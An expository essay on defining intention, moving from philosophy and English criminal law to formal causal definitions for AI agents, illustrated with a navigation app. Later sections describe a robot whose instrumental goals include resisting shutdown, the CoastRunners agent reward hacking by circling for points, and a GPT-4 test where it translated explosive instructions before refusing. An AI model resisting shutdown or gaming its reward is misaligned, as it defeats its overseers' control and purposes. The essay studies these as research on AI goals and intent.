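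Philippa Foot had raised a similar problem in 1967. In her example, a fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave and traps a party of explorers inside. They blow him up with dynamite and explain that they only wanted him in small pieces and never intended to kill him. Foot thought this excuse was absurd because the death is too close to the explosion to count as a separate effect. Anyone who agrees with her needs to explain how close two effects must be to count as one.

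Duff suggests that if one effect logically guarantees another, because of what the effects mean, whoever intends the first also intends the second. Someone who intends to conceal a corpse therefore intends to prevent its burial. But Duff recognises that this criterion can be harder to apply than the judgements it is meant to explain. A man who beheads Pat to try out his new guillotine surely intends to kill her, and that is clearer than whether the link between beheading and death is logical or physiological. The criterion also fails to cover a man who blows up a plane in mid-air to collect the insurance on its cargo. He surely intends to kill the passengers, but their deaths do not follow logically from the explosion.

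Duff therefore considers a looser criterion, on which two effects are inseparable if the first can't occur without the second. He admits he is uncertain about it. By this criterion, Terror Bomber probably intends to kill the children, since no real bomb leaves children looking dead for years and then lets them recover. But if the school is close enough to the munitions plant, no real bomb could destroy the plant and spare the children. A criterion loose enough to rule out Terror Bomber's excuse then seems to make Strategic Bomber an intentional killer too.

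William FitzPatrick proposes asking instead how the two effects are related. The fat man's death consists in his being blown to pieces and is not a later effect of it, whereas the destruction of the plant and the deaths next door are separate effects of the same bombs. This approach handles the cave and guillotine cases. It works for Terror Bomber only if we consider his actual plan, which is to blow up the children so that the enemy believes they are dead. Bratman's three roles support this reading of the plan, because Terror Bomber works out how to kill children, not how to fake their deaths. Bennett later stopped defining an intended means by what the plan strictly requires, but he still thought the counterfactual question was the best hope of distinguishing the bombers.

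Warren Quinn replied in 1989 by asking instead whether the agent intended to involve the victims in something because involving them would serve his purpose. Terror Bomber needs the children to be there when the bombs fall, while Strategic Bomber's plan would work just as well if the school were empty. This is in effect a removal test applied to the victims, and it separates the bombers without having to decide whether "dead" and "apparently dead" are different effects. But it doesn't establish what harm the agent intended, since a doctor who recruits patients for a safe experiment also needs them to be there. It helps determine whether someone was using people, but a court that has to decide whether a defendant intended to kill will still need an account of closeness.

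### Deviant causal chains

Davidson pointed out a different difficulty for his own theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that he could be if he loosened his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief caused the movement they would have justified, and without them he would have held on, but he did not drop the man intentionally.

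The climber therefore passes the but-for test for acting on a reason even though he did not act on one. In 1963, Davidson hoped that someone could state sufficient conditions for intentional action. Ten years later, in the essay that contains the climber example, he concluded that nobody could do so without using the notion of intention.

In another of Davidson's examples, the causal chain goes wrong outside the agent's body. A gunman shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman intended the death and it happened because he fired, but he got what he wanted by luck. Similarly, if the commuter's false reports crashed the app, and drivers who had lost their directions happened to avoid the main road, the road would be empty by accident, even though he intended it to be empty.

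The usual response to the pigs case is to require that the effect come about in roughly the way the agent planned. This requirement rules out both the pigs and the crash, but "roughly" leaves borderline cases, such as a gunman who aims at the heart and hits the head.

The climber had no plan to depart from, so his case needs a different solution. Christopher Peacocke and others require that the details of the movement depend on the details of the intention. A climber who meant to drop his companion could let the rope out slowly, wait for a louder gust of wind, or use a safer way of shedding the weight if he noticed one. A climber whose hand slips from nerves can't make these adjustments. Duff's second condition, that the agent would switch to a much more efficient method if he saw one, also excludes the unnerved climber, whom the first condition lets through.

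This repair works for the climber but not for every deviant chain. Imagine a neuroscientist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and stimulates his nerves so that his arm carries out each one exactly. His movements then depend in detail on his intentions, but some philosophers think that she, rather than he, is moving his arm. Others see little difference between her and an artificial nerve. On their view, the man is acting and the repair gives the right answer.

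### An intervener who never acts

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt described a man named Black who wants Jones to do something, say shoot Smith. Black can control what Jones does but would rather not reveal his involvement, so he will step in only if Jones is about to decide against the shooting. Jones shoots Smith for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes.

Frankfurt was arguing that people can be responsible for what they do even if they couldn't have done otherwise. His story is also a counterexample to the but-for test for acting on a reason. If Jones had lacked his reason, Black would have made him shoot anyway, so the reason appears to have made no difference. Black is a backup cause, like Billy with his rock. Duff's method for the wallet doesn't help because it adds a second desire of the agent's own, whereas Black's wishes are not among Jones's motives.

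Halpern and Pearl's repair for backup causes works here. If we remove Jones's reason while holding fixed the fact that Black did not intervene, Jones doesn't shoot, so his reason was an actual cause of the shooting. As with the rock, we have to imagine an odd situation, in which Black sees Jones changing his mind and lets him. Philosophers still dispute whether Frankfurt's story proves his point about responsibility, since Black may not be able to predict an undetermined choice in time to prevent it. That dispute doesn't affect the explanation of why Jones fired.

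### Masked and vanishing dispositions

Bratman's third role involves a disposition, because Terror Bomber would follow the children if they moved. On the simplest account, something has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way when triggered. A lump of sugar, for example, is soluble if it would dissolve when placed in water. Davidson thought that a single test of this kind might define solubility but not desires, since desires also show in feelings and other actions. Even properties simpler than desires do not fit the definition.

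A disposition can be present but masked. In Mark Johnston's example, packing material inside a fragile glass would keep it from breaking if someone dropped it, but the glass is still fragile. Other dispositions disappear when we test for them. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that cuts the current as soon as anything touches the wire, so anyone who tests the wire by touching it will find it dead.

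An intention can be masked, or it can vanish when tested. If Terror Bomber has too little fuel to reach the second building, he won't follow the children there, but the lack of fuel only masks his intention. Or suppose that news of the children's move would make him picture them walking down the street in pairs, lose heart and fly home. The test itself would then remove his intention. In both cases he fully intends to kill the children before the news arrives, even though he wouldn't follow them.

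As a repair, David Lewis proposed in 1997 that something has a disposition if it has an internal property that would produce the response, provided it kept that property for long enough after the trigger. The wire would conduct if it stayed as it is now, and Terror Bomber would have followed the children if he had kept his resolve. The repair works for vanishing dispositions but not for masked ones, because the packed glass keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break.

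The common remedy for masks is to specify ordinary conditions, such as a glass without packing or a plane with enough fuel. This gives the right answer, but someone has to decide what is ordinary, just as someone has to set the standard for a malfunction. In 2008, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggested replacing the single test with many. A glass is fragile if it would break in enough of the possible situations in which people drop or knock it, so one situation with packing material makes little difference. The vagueness of "enough" is acceptable because "fragile" is vague too. The suggestion also makes sense for an investigator, because one failed prediction about what a person would have done is weak evidence that she lacked the intention.

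### Direct and oblique intention in English law

English courts often deal with defendants like Strategic Bomber. The vocabulary for them comes from Jeremy Bentham, whom Duff quotes. Bentham says a person directly intends a consequence if the prospect of producing it helped cause him to act. He obliquely intends it if he had it in mind and thought it likely, but the prospect of producing it did not help cause him to act.

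Duff's example is Mr Barrett, who tried to free some Fenian friends from jail by exploding a bomb against the prison wall. The explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby, and the court convicted him of murder on the ground that he must have known death was likely. By the test of failure, he didn't intend to kill them, since his plan needed only a hole in the wall. Duff agrees that Barrett didn't intend the deaths, but argues that if he was certain people would die, he killed them *intentionally*. For Duff, we intend the effects we act in order to bring about, but we can also bring about other effects intentionally if we expect them and are properly answerable for them.

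Judges have not always distinguished what a person intends from what he does intentionally. In *Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge said that a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester clearly intends to go there. Duff disagrees. If the man only wants to get out of London and takes the first plane available, landing at Luton would suit him equally well. On Duff's account, he goes to Manchester intentionally without intending to go there.

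Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. The present rule on foreseen deaths comes from *Woollin* (1998), in which a father killed his baby son by throwing him onto a hard surface. The House of Lords held that when a defendant did not aim to kill or seriously injure, a jury may find the necessary intention only if death or serious injury was virtually certain to result and he realised this. This test is narrower than Bentham's oblique intention, which required only that the consequence appear likely. Lawyers still disagree about whether a jury that is sure of both points must find intention or is only allowed to.

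Leaving aside the law of war, a jury could therefore find that Strategic Bomber intended to kill the children. But the commuter was at most reckless about delaying the ambulance, because a false traffic report is far from virtually certain to have that result.

The broad and narrow senses led to different verdicts in the case of Mr Steane, who broadcast for the Germans in the Second World War because they threatened him and his family. After the war, a court convicted him of doing acts likely to assist the enemy with intent to assist them. The appeal court overturned the conviction because he might have intended only to save his family. The test of failure supports the appeal court, since a broadcast that did not help the Germans would still have kept his family out of a concentration camp. If intention includes everything a person knows he will bring about, Steane did intend to assist the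 enemy, and his proper defence was duress. Duff notes that the problem of closeness arises here too. If "assisting" the enemy means doing what they ask, then broadcasting for them is assisting them, and Steane could not have intended one without the other.

### Knobe's chairman

Duff thinks that whether someone brought about a side effect intentionally is partly a moral question. A man who crosses a snowy lawn knows that he will mark the snow, but we wouldn't normally say that he marks it intentionally unless there was some reason to leave it unmarked. Duff treats good side effects differently. He imagines an employer who opens a factory in a poor area purely because labour there is cheap, knowing that this will help the unemployed. Duff thinks the employer does not help them intentionally.

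In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested this kind of difference on people in a Manhattan park. Half of them read a short story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment." He only wants to make as much profit as he can, so the company starts the programme and the environment suffers. The other half read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment. Knobe then asked whether the chairman had intentionally harmed, or helped, the environment.

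Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said that he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap, 77% against 30%, with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to the top of a hill without caring whether this puts them in danger or takes them out of it.

In 2018, an international project, Many Labs 2, replicated the result of the chairman experiment with almost 8,000 people. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that he had acted intentionally. The average rating was about 5.3 for the harm and 2.2 for the help, a gap at least as large as Knobe's.

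The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, and the test of failure has the same result. The company would have made its profit whatever happened to the environment, so the environmental effect was a side effect each time. Knobe concluded that moral evaluation is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. Other researchers think that participants were using the word "intentionally" to express blame. Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle found that when people could choose among several descriptions, most preferred to say that the chairman had harmed the environment knowingly. In other experiments, people were less willing to say that harming the environment was his *intention* than that he had harmed it intentionally. This is close to Duff's distinction, and it suggests that ordinary speakers can separate what someone aimed at from what they blame him for, if the question allows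 them to.

The choice of question would matter in an inquiry into the navigation app. Residents who know that the company foresaw the extra traffic will probably say that it jammed their street intentionally. But when an investigator asks them whether the company's plan would have failed if the street had stayed empty, they may well say no.

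## Definitions of intention for artificial agents

Investigators can ask the navigation company's staff whether their plan would have failed if the street had stayed empty. They can't ask the app, which may not have plans or desires at all. Several researchers have therefore defined intention by what an agent would do in other circumstances. Under most of their definitions, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome in advance would leave it with no reason to act as it does. Under others, it intends an outcome if making that outcome impossible would lead it to act differently.

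An agent here is anything that chooses among actions. Its utility is a number representing how good an outcome is by the measure that guides the agent's choices, such as the minutes the app saves each driver.

### Securing an outcome in advance

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities in the agent's own causal model. They start from the idea that an agent intends to affect something if it would not have acted if its action could not have affected that thing.

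This fails when an agent has two motives. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. By the simple test he intended neither death. Duff's man with the lost wallet raised the same difficulty, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with it by securing several things at once. An agent that does *a* intends to affect the variables O if some set of variables O′ includes O and meets two conditions:

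1. EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′; O′ ← O′ₐ), where the maximum is over the alternatives a′ in a reference set; and
2. no smaller part of O′ meets the first condition.

EU is expected utility, and "O′ ← O′ₐ" means that the variables in O′ take the values they would have had under *a*. In words, if those values were guaranteed whatever the agent did, some other action would be at least as good as *a*. Louis would get 100 units without a bomb if both deaths were guaranteed, but only 50 if one were. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains both deaths, so he intends to affect both.

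We can know which variables an agent intends to affect without knowing which result it wants. A surgeon who removes part of a lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but he doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation goes wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended result is the one with the highest expected utility among those the agent thinks its action might produce. They admit that this sounds odd when that result is unlikely, since we would hardly say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hoping to win five million dollars intends to win it.

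### One jam, two models of the app

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, think the rule about the best result is a mistake. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gets utility when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm even more utility, although it can't make her fall asleep. Under the rule, the algorithm intends only the "watching" she does while asleep, because that is the best result available. Ward and colleagues want a definition under which it intends only the watching she does while awake, so they define intention for particular outcomes in particular circumstances.

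Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, and let π̂ be an alternative it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given situation if that outcome belongs to a set of outcomes Y, secured in a set of situations W that includes the given one, such that

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y secured in W]

and no smaller Y or W would do. "Secured" means that the outcomes are what they would have been under π. (W can differ from one outcome to another.) The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in Y anyway. When the right side is at least as large, causing Y was the agent's reason for choosing π over π̂.

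Suppose the navigation app either diverts drivers onto the residential street or leaves them on the main road, and its utility is the number of minutes it saves each driver. Diverting them saves two minutes each and fills the street with cars. Two models fit these facts.

In model (a), the residential street is the shortcut, so driving down it saves time. In model (b), the app sends its users over a new bridge, which saves them two minutes. The queue for the bridge then pushes drivers who don't use the app onto the residential street.

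| Model | Divert | Main road | Main road, residential traffic secured | Main road, time saving secured | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) traffic as means | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | traffic and saving |
| (b) traffic as by-product | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | saving only |

In model (a), the traffic would be secured if the drivers took the shortcut from habit. The app could then leave them alone and they would still save two minutes. Its utility is 2 either way, so the inequality holds, and the app intended the residential traffic. In model (b), cars on the residential street don't benefit the app's users. Even if the street were certain to fill up, the app would still have to send its users over the bridge to save them any time. Its utility would be 2 if it did and 0 if it didn't, so the inequality fails, and the traffic was a side effect. Securing both the traffic and the saving would satisfy the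 inequality, but securing the saving alone is enough, so the smallest-set requirement excludes the traffic.

The residents see the same jam in both cases, and the removal test gives the same result, because the street would be clear without the diversion. The two models differ only in whether the saving depends on the traffic.

### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to something else. The residential traffic in model (a) is one. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching the robot off before it has finished. If the coffee would arrive without one of these steps, the robot could skip that step, so by their definition it intends all three. People who work on AI safety care about the definition because a robot could intend to resist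 being switched off even though no designer gave it that aim or wanted it to.

Part of the test needs no numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in a diagram of its causal model, a path of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. In model (b), no arrow leads from the residential traffic to the minutes saved, so an investigator could rule out intention from the diagram alone. If such a path exists, the outcome would be intended under some set of equations and probabilities, but not necessarily under the actual ones.

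The same paths mark an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent could do better or worse by controlling a variable independently of its other effects. Unlike an intention, which explains why an agent chose its policy, an incentive depends on what the best policies would gain from control. A company can therefore screen a design for incentives before anyone runs it, but this screening alone will sometimes raise concerns about goals that the finished system doesn't have.

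Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, in Halpern and Pearl's sense, within the agent's own model. That model may be wrong, so the result does not guarantee that the decision caused the outcome in reality.

### Almost certain side effects

These definitions would clear some very bad agents of intending the harm they cause. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies them to a man like Duff's plane bomber, who blows up his own plane for the insurance. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, a day's shopping 1, and the deaths of the passengers some negative amount *k*. If the payout were guaranteed, he would rather go shopping. If the deaths were guaranteed but not the payout, he would still plant the bomb, since 100 + *k* is more than 1 + *k*. Under these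 definitions, he therefore intended the payout but not the deaths.

Ashton's remedy is a second kind of intention, modelled on the law's oblique intent. Suppose an agent does *a* intending an outcome *o*. It obliquely intends a side effect *s* if either

- P(s | do(a)) > C, or
- P(s | do(a), o) > C

where C is a threshold between 0 and 1. The second line covers an unreliable bomb. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of going off, the passengers will probably be fine, and the first line doesn't apply. But if the owner gets what he wants, they are certain to die. Ashton follows a draft English bill here, which asks what would happen if the person succeeded in his purpose.

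In model (b), with a threshold of 95%, the app obliquely intends the traffic if its own model gives a 99% chance that the diversion fills the residential street. It doesn't obliquely intend a late ambulance that it expects on one morning in a hundred.

Ashton points out that the definition of oblique intent doesn't mention the agent's utility, which may be hard to discover. This is an advantage, although an investigator still has to establish that the agent directly intended something. The definition is also very inclusive. By planting the bomb, the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping. A surgeon obliquely, or perhaps directly, intends the injury that any operation involves, and Ashton accepts that the surgeon's excuse has to come from outside the theory of intention. The choice of C is also a legal judgement, because setting it at 0.5 would turn much of what English courts call recklessness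 into intention.

### Ruling an effect out

Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, starts from the opposite supposition. On his account, an effect is intended if the act would not have happened had the effect not been intended. Someone who puts a coin in a coffee machine gets coffee, loses the coin and wastes some water. She would keep putting coins in if the machine wasted no water, but not if it made no coffee.

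This definition is circular because "intended" appears on both sides. The test he builds on it avoids the circularity by replacing "had the effect not been intended" with blocking the effect itself, which he calls interference. Suppose we think people practise a sport to keep fit. In his causal model, sport leads to weight loss, which leads to fitness, which leads to a longer life. Sport also leads separately to medals. Any of these effects might be the aim, and they occur together, so we can't tell which by watching athletes train. But we can bar a random half of the athletes from competitions. If they train as often as the others, medals weren't among their reasons.

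Compagno's experiment removes the medals and measures how much people train, whereas an ordinary experiment on causes would stop people from training and count the medals. A council could test the navigation app in a similar way by closing the residential street to through traffic. In model (a), the app stops diverting drivers to the street because it no longer gains anything by doing so. In model (b), it keeps sending them over the bridge.

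The test can miss an intention when the agent has another sufficient motive. An athlete who wants both medals and fitness may train just as hard after the ban, and Louis would plant the bomb even if Rufus were wearing a bomb-proof vest. The test can also leave unclear which effect the agent wanted, because blocking an early effect blocks whatever depends on it. If athletes gave up when they could no longer lose weight, they might have wanted the weight loss or the fitness that follows from it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's larger sets solve the first problem in theory, but in a real experiment somebody has to think of the other motive and control for it.

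### A game-playing agent and GPT-4

To apply Ward and colleagues' main definition, we need to know the agent's utility and its model of the world, which nobody can simply read off a trained system, so they also give a behavioural version. An agent intended a set of outcomes if it changes its policy when we guarantee those outcomes, and no smaller set would produce a change. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that would choose the best policy under every possible intervention and that abandons its original policy whenever another is equally good.

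Ward and colleagues applied this behavioural test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses an obstacle course to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of it instead, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end, and by this test it had never intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped running to the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin. A strict test would also guarantee the coin in combination with other outcomes, which is impractical. Ward and colleagues therefore claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour.

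Ward and colleagues tested language models by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that an outcome was already secured. They told GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, that the user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 replied that the user should call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

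In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", as an instrumental goal, and then moved on to "banana".

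In the last case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. On a naive reading, GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, because its behaviour changed once he already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised that the instructions were for an explosive until the user named it, in which case it never intended to teach him. Or it may have known all along, and the word "C-4" made it put more weight on avoiding harm and less on being helpful.

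A repair test is supposed to change one thing, but the added sentence both secured an outcome and told the model what the text was about. An experimenter could separate these effects by naming the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, its first refusal would be no evidence of an intention to teach. The aspirin case has a milder version of the same problem, because the news of an ambulance also makes the emergency sound more certain. These cases are also single conversations, and a model's answers vary with small changes in wording, so they are better as illustrations of how to run the test than as evidence of what GPT-4 generally intends.

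### A measure of goal-directedness

Even a thermostat passes the behavioural test, because it turns the heating off when the room is already warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model the system as a rational agent. That suggests measuring how well a goal accounts for what a system does.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, which MacDermott and other researchers proposed in 2024, is one such measure. Take a system that chooses among *n* options in each situation *x*, and a candidate utility function U. Imagine a family of simulated agents that pursue U with different degrees of determination β. An agent in this family chooses option *d* with probability

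π_β(d | x) ∝ exp(β · E[U | do(d), x])

When β is zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The system's goal-directedness towards U is

max over β of E_π[log₂ π_β(d | x) − log₂(1/n)]

where the average is over what the system actually does. The formula measures how much better we can predict the system by assuming that it pursues U than by guessing at random.

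Suppose the app chooses among four routes, one of which is quickest while the other three are equally slow. If it always picks the quickest, its goal-directedness towards short trips is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If it picks that route 70% of the time, the figure is about 0.64 bits, and if it picks at random, zero. Goal-directedness is also zero for any goal that the choice of route can't affect, since every option then has the same expected utility and all the simulated agents choose at random.

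A high score doesn't distinguish means from by-products. If the quickest route always happens to fill the residential street, the app scores 2 bits each for the goal of shortening trips and the goal of annoying the residents. The CoinRun agent's record during training would have been ambiguous in the same way, because the coin was always at the end of the level. To tell the goals apart, we have to find or create situations in which they lead to different choices.

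### The agent's model, its options and the choice of variables

Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the agent's own model of the world. Ward and colleagues discuss a philosophers' example in which Louis plans to kill his uncle and is driving to the uncle's house. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are two different people, so he didn't intentionally kill either of them. Similarly, a navigation app whose model has no variable for traffic on residential streets can't intend that traffic, even if every minute the app saves depends on that traffic.

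This seems right for intention, but it is convenient for a company that would prefer its product not to predict the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this problem in their definition of blame. In their example, a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warning prescribes it to a patient with a heart condition, and the drug kills the patient. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warning. An investigator could likewise ask what the app would have predicted with the street data that a careful company would have supplied. The answer would bear on blame but would not change the finding about intention.

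The result also depends on the alternatives in the reference set. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to his utility, any rescue subtracts 1 for the trouble, and saving Tom and Jim subtracts another 10.5 because it would ruin his new shoes. He saves George, for a utility of 9, rather than Tom and Jim, for 8.5. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he didn't intend to protect his shoes, because they are safe either way. If we add the option of saving Tom and Jim, he did, because he would have saved the two men if his shoes had been safe regardless. The second answer is clearly better, but we get it only by deciding beforehand to include the more moral option in the reference set.

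Whether an action counts as intentional sometimes depends entirely on which alternatives the modeller lists. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends an *action* only if it had an alternative and expected none of its alternatives to be better. They apply this to Davidson's climber, whose nerves made him loosen his grip on the rope. They argue that he had no alternative at that moment, so he didn't let go intentionally. That verdict is right, but the definition gives it only if the modeller has already judged that the climber had no choice.

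The third choice is how to divide the world into variables. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would send it onto a loop of track where it would hit one man, whose body would stop it. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, and the trolley stops because it hits him, then whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only a variable for his death, and the trolley stops because of that, she intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest the second model for somebody who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is the problem of closeness again, and the definition leaves it to the modeller to settle by choosing the variables. In model (a), an unsympathetic modeller could use a single variable for "cars on the residential street" and "ambulance blocked", and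 the app would then intend to block ambulances.

A model with too few variables can also miss an intention. Suppose a student studies for an exam because she wants good grades and the job they will bring. She values each at 10 and studying at −1. If the grades were secured, the job would follow and she wouldn't study. If only the job were secured, she would still study for the grades. The smallest sufficient set is therefore the grades alone, so by the definition she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. Securing both the accomplishment and the job would stop her studying, but securing either alone would not, so by the definition she now intends to get the job. The fix is reasonable, but a modeller has to notice that the first answer is wrong to know that the extra variable is needed.

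An investigator can at least report under which of these choices the verdict holds. If the app intended the residential traffic under every sensible list of options and every sensible set of variables, the dependence on the model matters little.

### What conduct reveals about perceived harm

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much investigators can learn about a system's beliefs when they can't experiment on it and have only a record of what it did and what followed. They generously assume that the agent has a causal model of the world, chooses what is best according to that model, and is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where we observed it.

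Even then, the agent's choices in other environments may be unpredictable. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two models fit all the results to date exactly. Suppose patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In the first model, the first treatment succeeds in 80% of these patients and the second in 20%. In the second model, the figures are 40% and 80%. The system will choose the first treatment if it has learned the first model and the second treatment if it has learned the second, but its past behaviour doesn't show which it has learned. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if an agent knows only that its environment has changed, and not how, we can't rule out any of its possible choices.

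Perceived harm is the harm that an agent's decision does according to the agent's own model. Bellot and colleagues use the counterfactual comparison with a default decision. Let an outcome be either good or bad for a person, let p₀ be the probability of a good outcome under the default, and let p be its probability under the decision the agent took. The perceived harm is the probability, in the agent's model, that the outcome would be good under the default and bad under the decision. All that the record establishes is that

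max(0, p₀ − p) ≤ perceived harm ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p)

These limits follow from a step in the paper's proof. The printed theorem has p where that step requires 1 − p. The printed version can't be correct, because it would assign the maximum harm to a decision that always turns out well when the default does too. According to the paper's introduction, perceived harm can't be inferred from behaviour alone, while the theorem is about inferring it approximately. The two statements are compatible if the introduction means that the exact amount can't be inferred.

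In Richens and colleagues' example of two treatments, half of the patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with either one. Each treatment could therefore harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. An AI doctor that knew these survival rates perfectly might believe that its treatment harmed nobody, or that every patient who died under treatment would have lived without it. It would prescribe the same drug and get the same results in either case. This is the same difficulty as with Ann and the aspirin.

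The record is sometimes more informative. Suppose 95% of ambulances arrive on time when the app leaves drivers on the main road and 90% when it diverts them. A grounded app that kept track of ambulances would then have to believe that between 5% and 10% of all ambulances would be late if it diverted drivers but on time if it didn't.

Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair, from the agent's point of view, if the agent expects that a person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group, such as another race or sex. The corresponding result for fairness is that every possible record is compatible both with an agent that believes its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense and with one that believes they are far from it.

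These limits apply to watching an agent in one environment. Bellot and colleagues show that observing it in several environments, each with different interventions, narrows the range of choices it might make in a new one. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test depends on such interventions. But an agent that perceives a harm has foreseen it, and may not have intended it. If the ambulance figures showed that the app expected some late arrivals, an investigator who wanted to know whether it intended them would still have to guarantee or prevent the delays and see whether the app changed its routes.

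## Harm from competence and harm from incompetence

Suppose the navigation company releases an update that makes its app better at finding quick routes and changes nothing else. If the shortcut preference jams the residential street by itself, as in case A, the update will probably make the jam worse, because the app will find the shortcut for more drivers. But if the street jams because the app can't detect that its feed of road closures is stale, an app that could detect this would ignore the feed, and the street would clear.

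In a capability test, investigators hold the system's aims and situation fixed and vary its ability. If the harm grows as ability rises, it comes from competence, and if it shrinks, it comes from incompetence. The aims can be very modest. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, says that a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. By this definition, a chess program can have the goal of capturing a queen.

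### Raising and lowering ability

Dung uses one half of the capability test to detect misalignment. If a system's greater capability makes it behave worse by its designers' standards than a less capable system, the cause must be misalignment. A chess program that loses to mediocre players doesn't meet this condition, since a stronger program with the same goal would lose less often.

Dung's main example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI rewarded the agent with the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the route. The agent found a place where it could circle indefinitely, crashing into a wall and another boat, and scored more than it could have by racing. This reward hacking took some skill. A less able agent might never have found the loop and might have raced as OpenAI wanted.

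Dung also argues, without comparing the agent to a second system, that inability is a poor explanation of why it didn't race. People can easily take part in the race but often can't match the agent's score, so circling for points was harder than racing. Dung similarly infers that GPT-3 had the necessary knowledge of mathematics all along, because it did better when the prompt told it to think step by step. That inference is weaker, because writing out intermediate steps may give a model an ability it lacks when it answers immediately.

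A harm can grow with a system's capability even when the system has the goals its designers intended, if a user applies it to a purpose they didn't intend. Voice-cloning software becomes more useful to fraudsters as the clones improve. An investigator who runs the capability test therefore has to run the user test too before concluding that the system is misaligned.

The investigator also has to say which ability to change. In case B (s = 100, m = 150), if the app becomes better at detecting stale data, m falls to zero and the street clears, as in the repair test. If it becomes better at finding shortcuts and s rises to 150, traffic rises from 350 to 400 cars an hour and the jam gets worse. An update that made both changes would leave 250 cars an hour and a clear street. If the update instead raised s to 250, with m still at zero, traffic would be back at 350 cars an hour and the jam would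 come entirely from competence.

It is also hard to change a trained system's ability without changing its aims, because more training can affect both. Lowering ability is usually easier, because an experimenter can take away a tool or limit the time for each decision without retraining the system. Even then, comparing two levels of ability may not be enough. A very poor CoastRunners agent would crash at the start, a middling one would race, and an excellent one would circle for points, so the result depends on which two the experimenter compares.

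### Threat models and single events

The distinction between competence and incompetence comes from *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), which applies it to threat models, or accounts of where harm from AI might come from and therefore how to prevent it. In threat models of misdirected competence, the danger arises from AI systems that are highly competent at some set of tasks, while in threat models of incompetence it arises from systems that are incompetent at some set of tasks.

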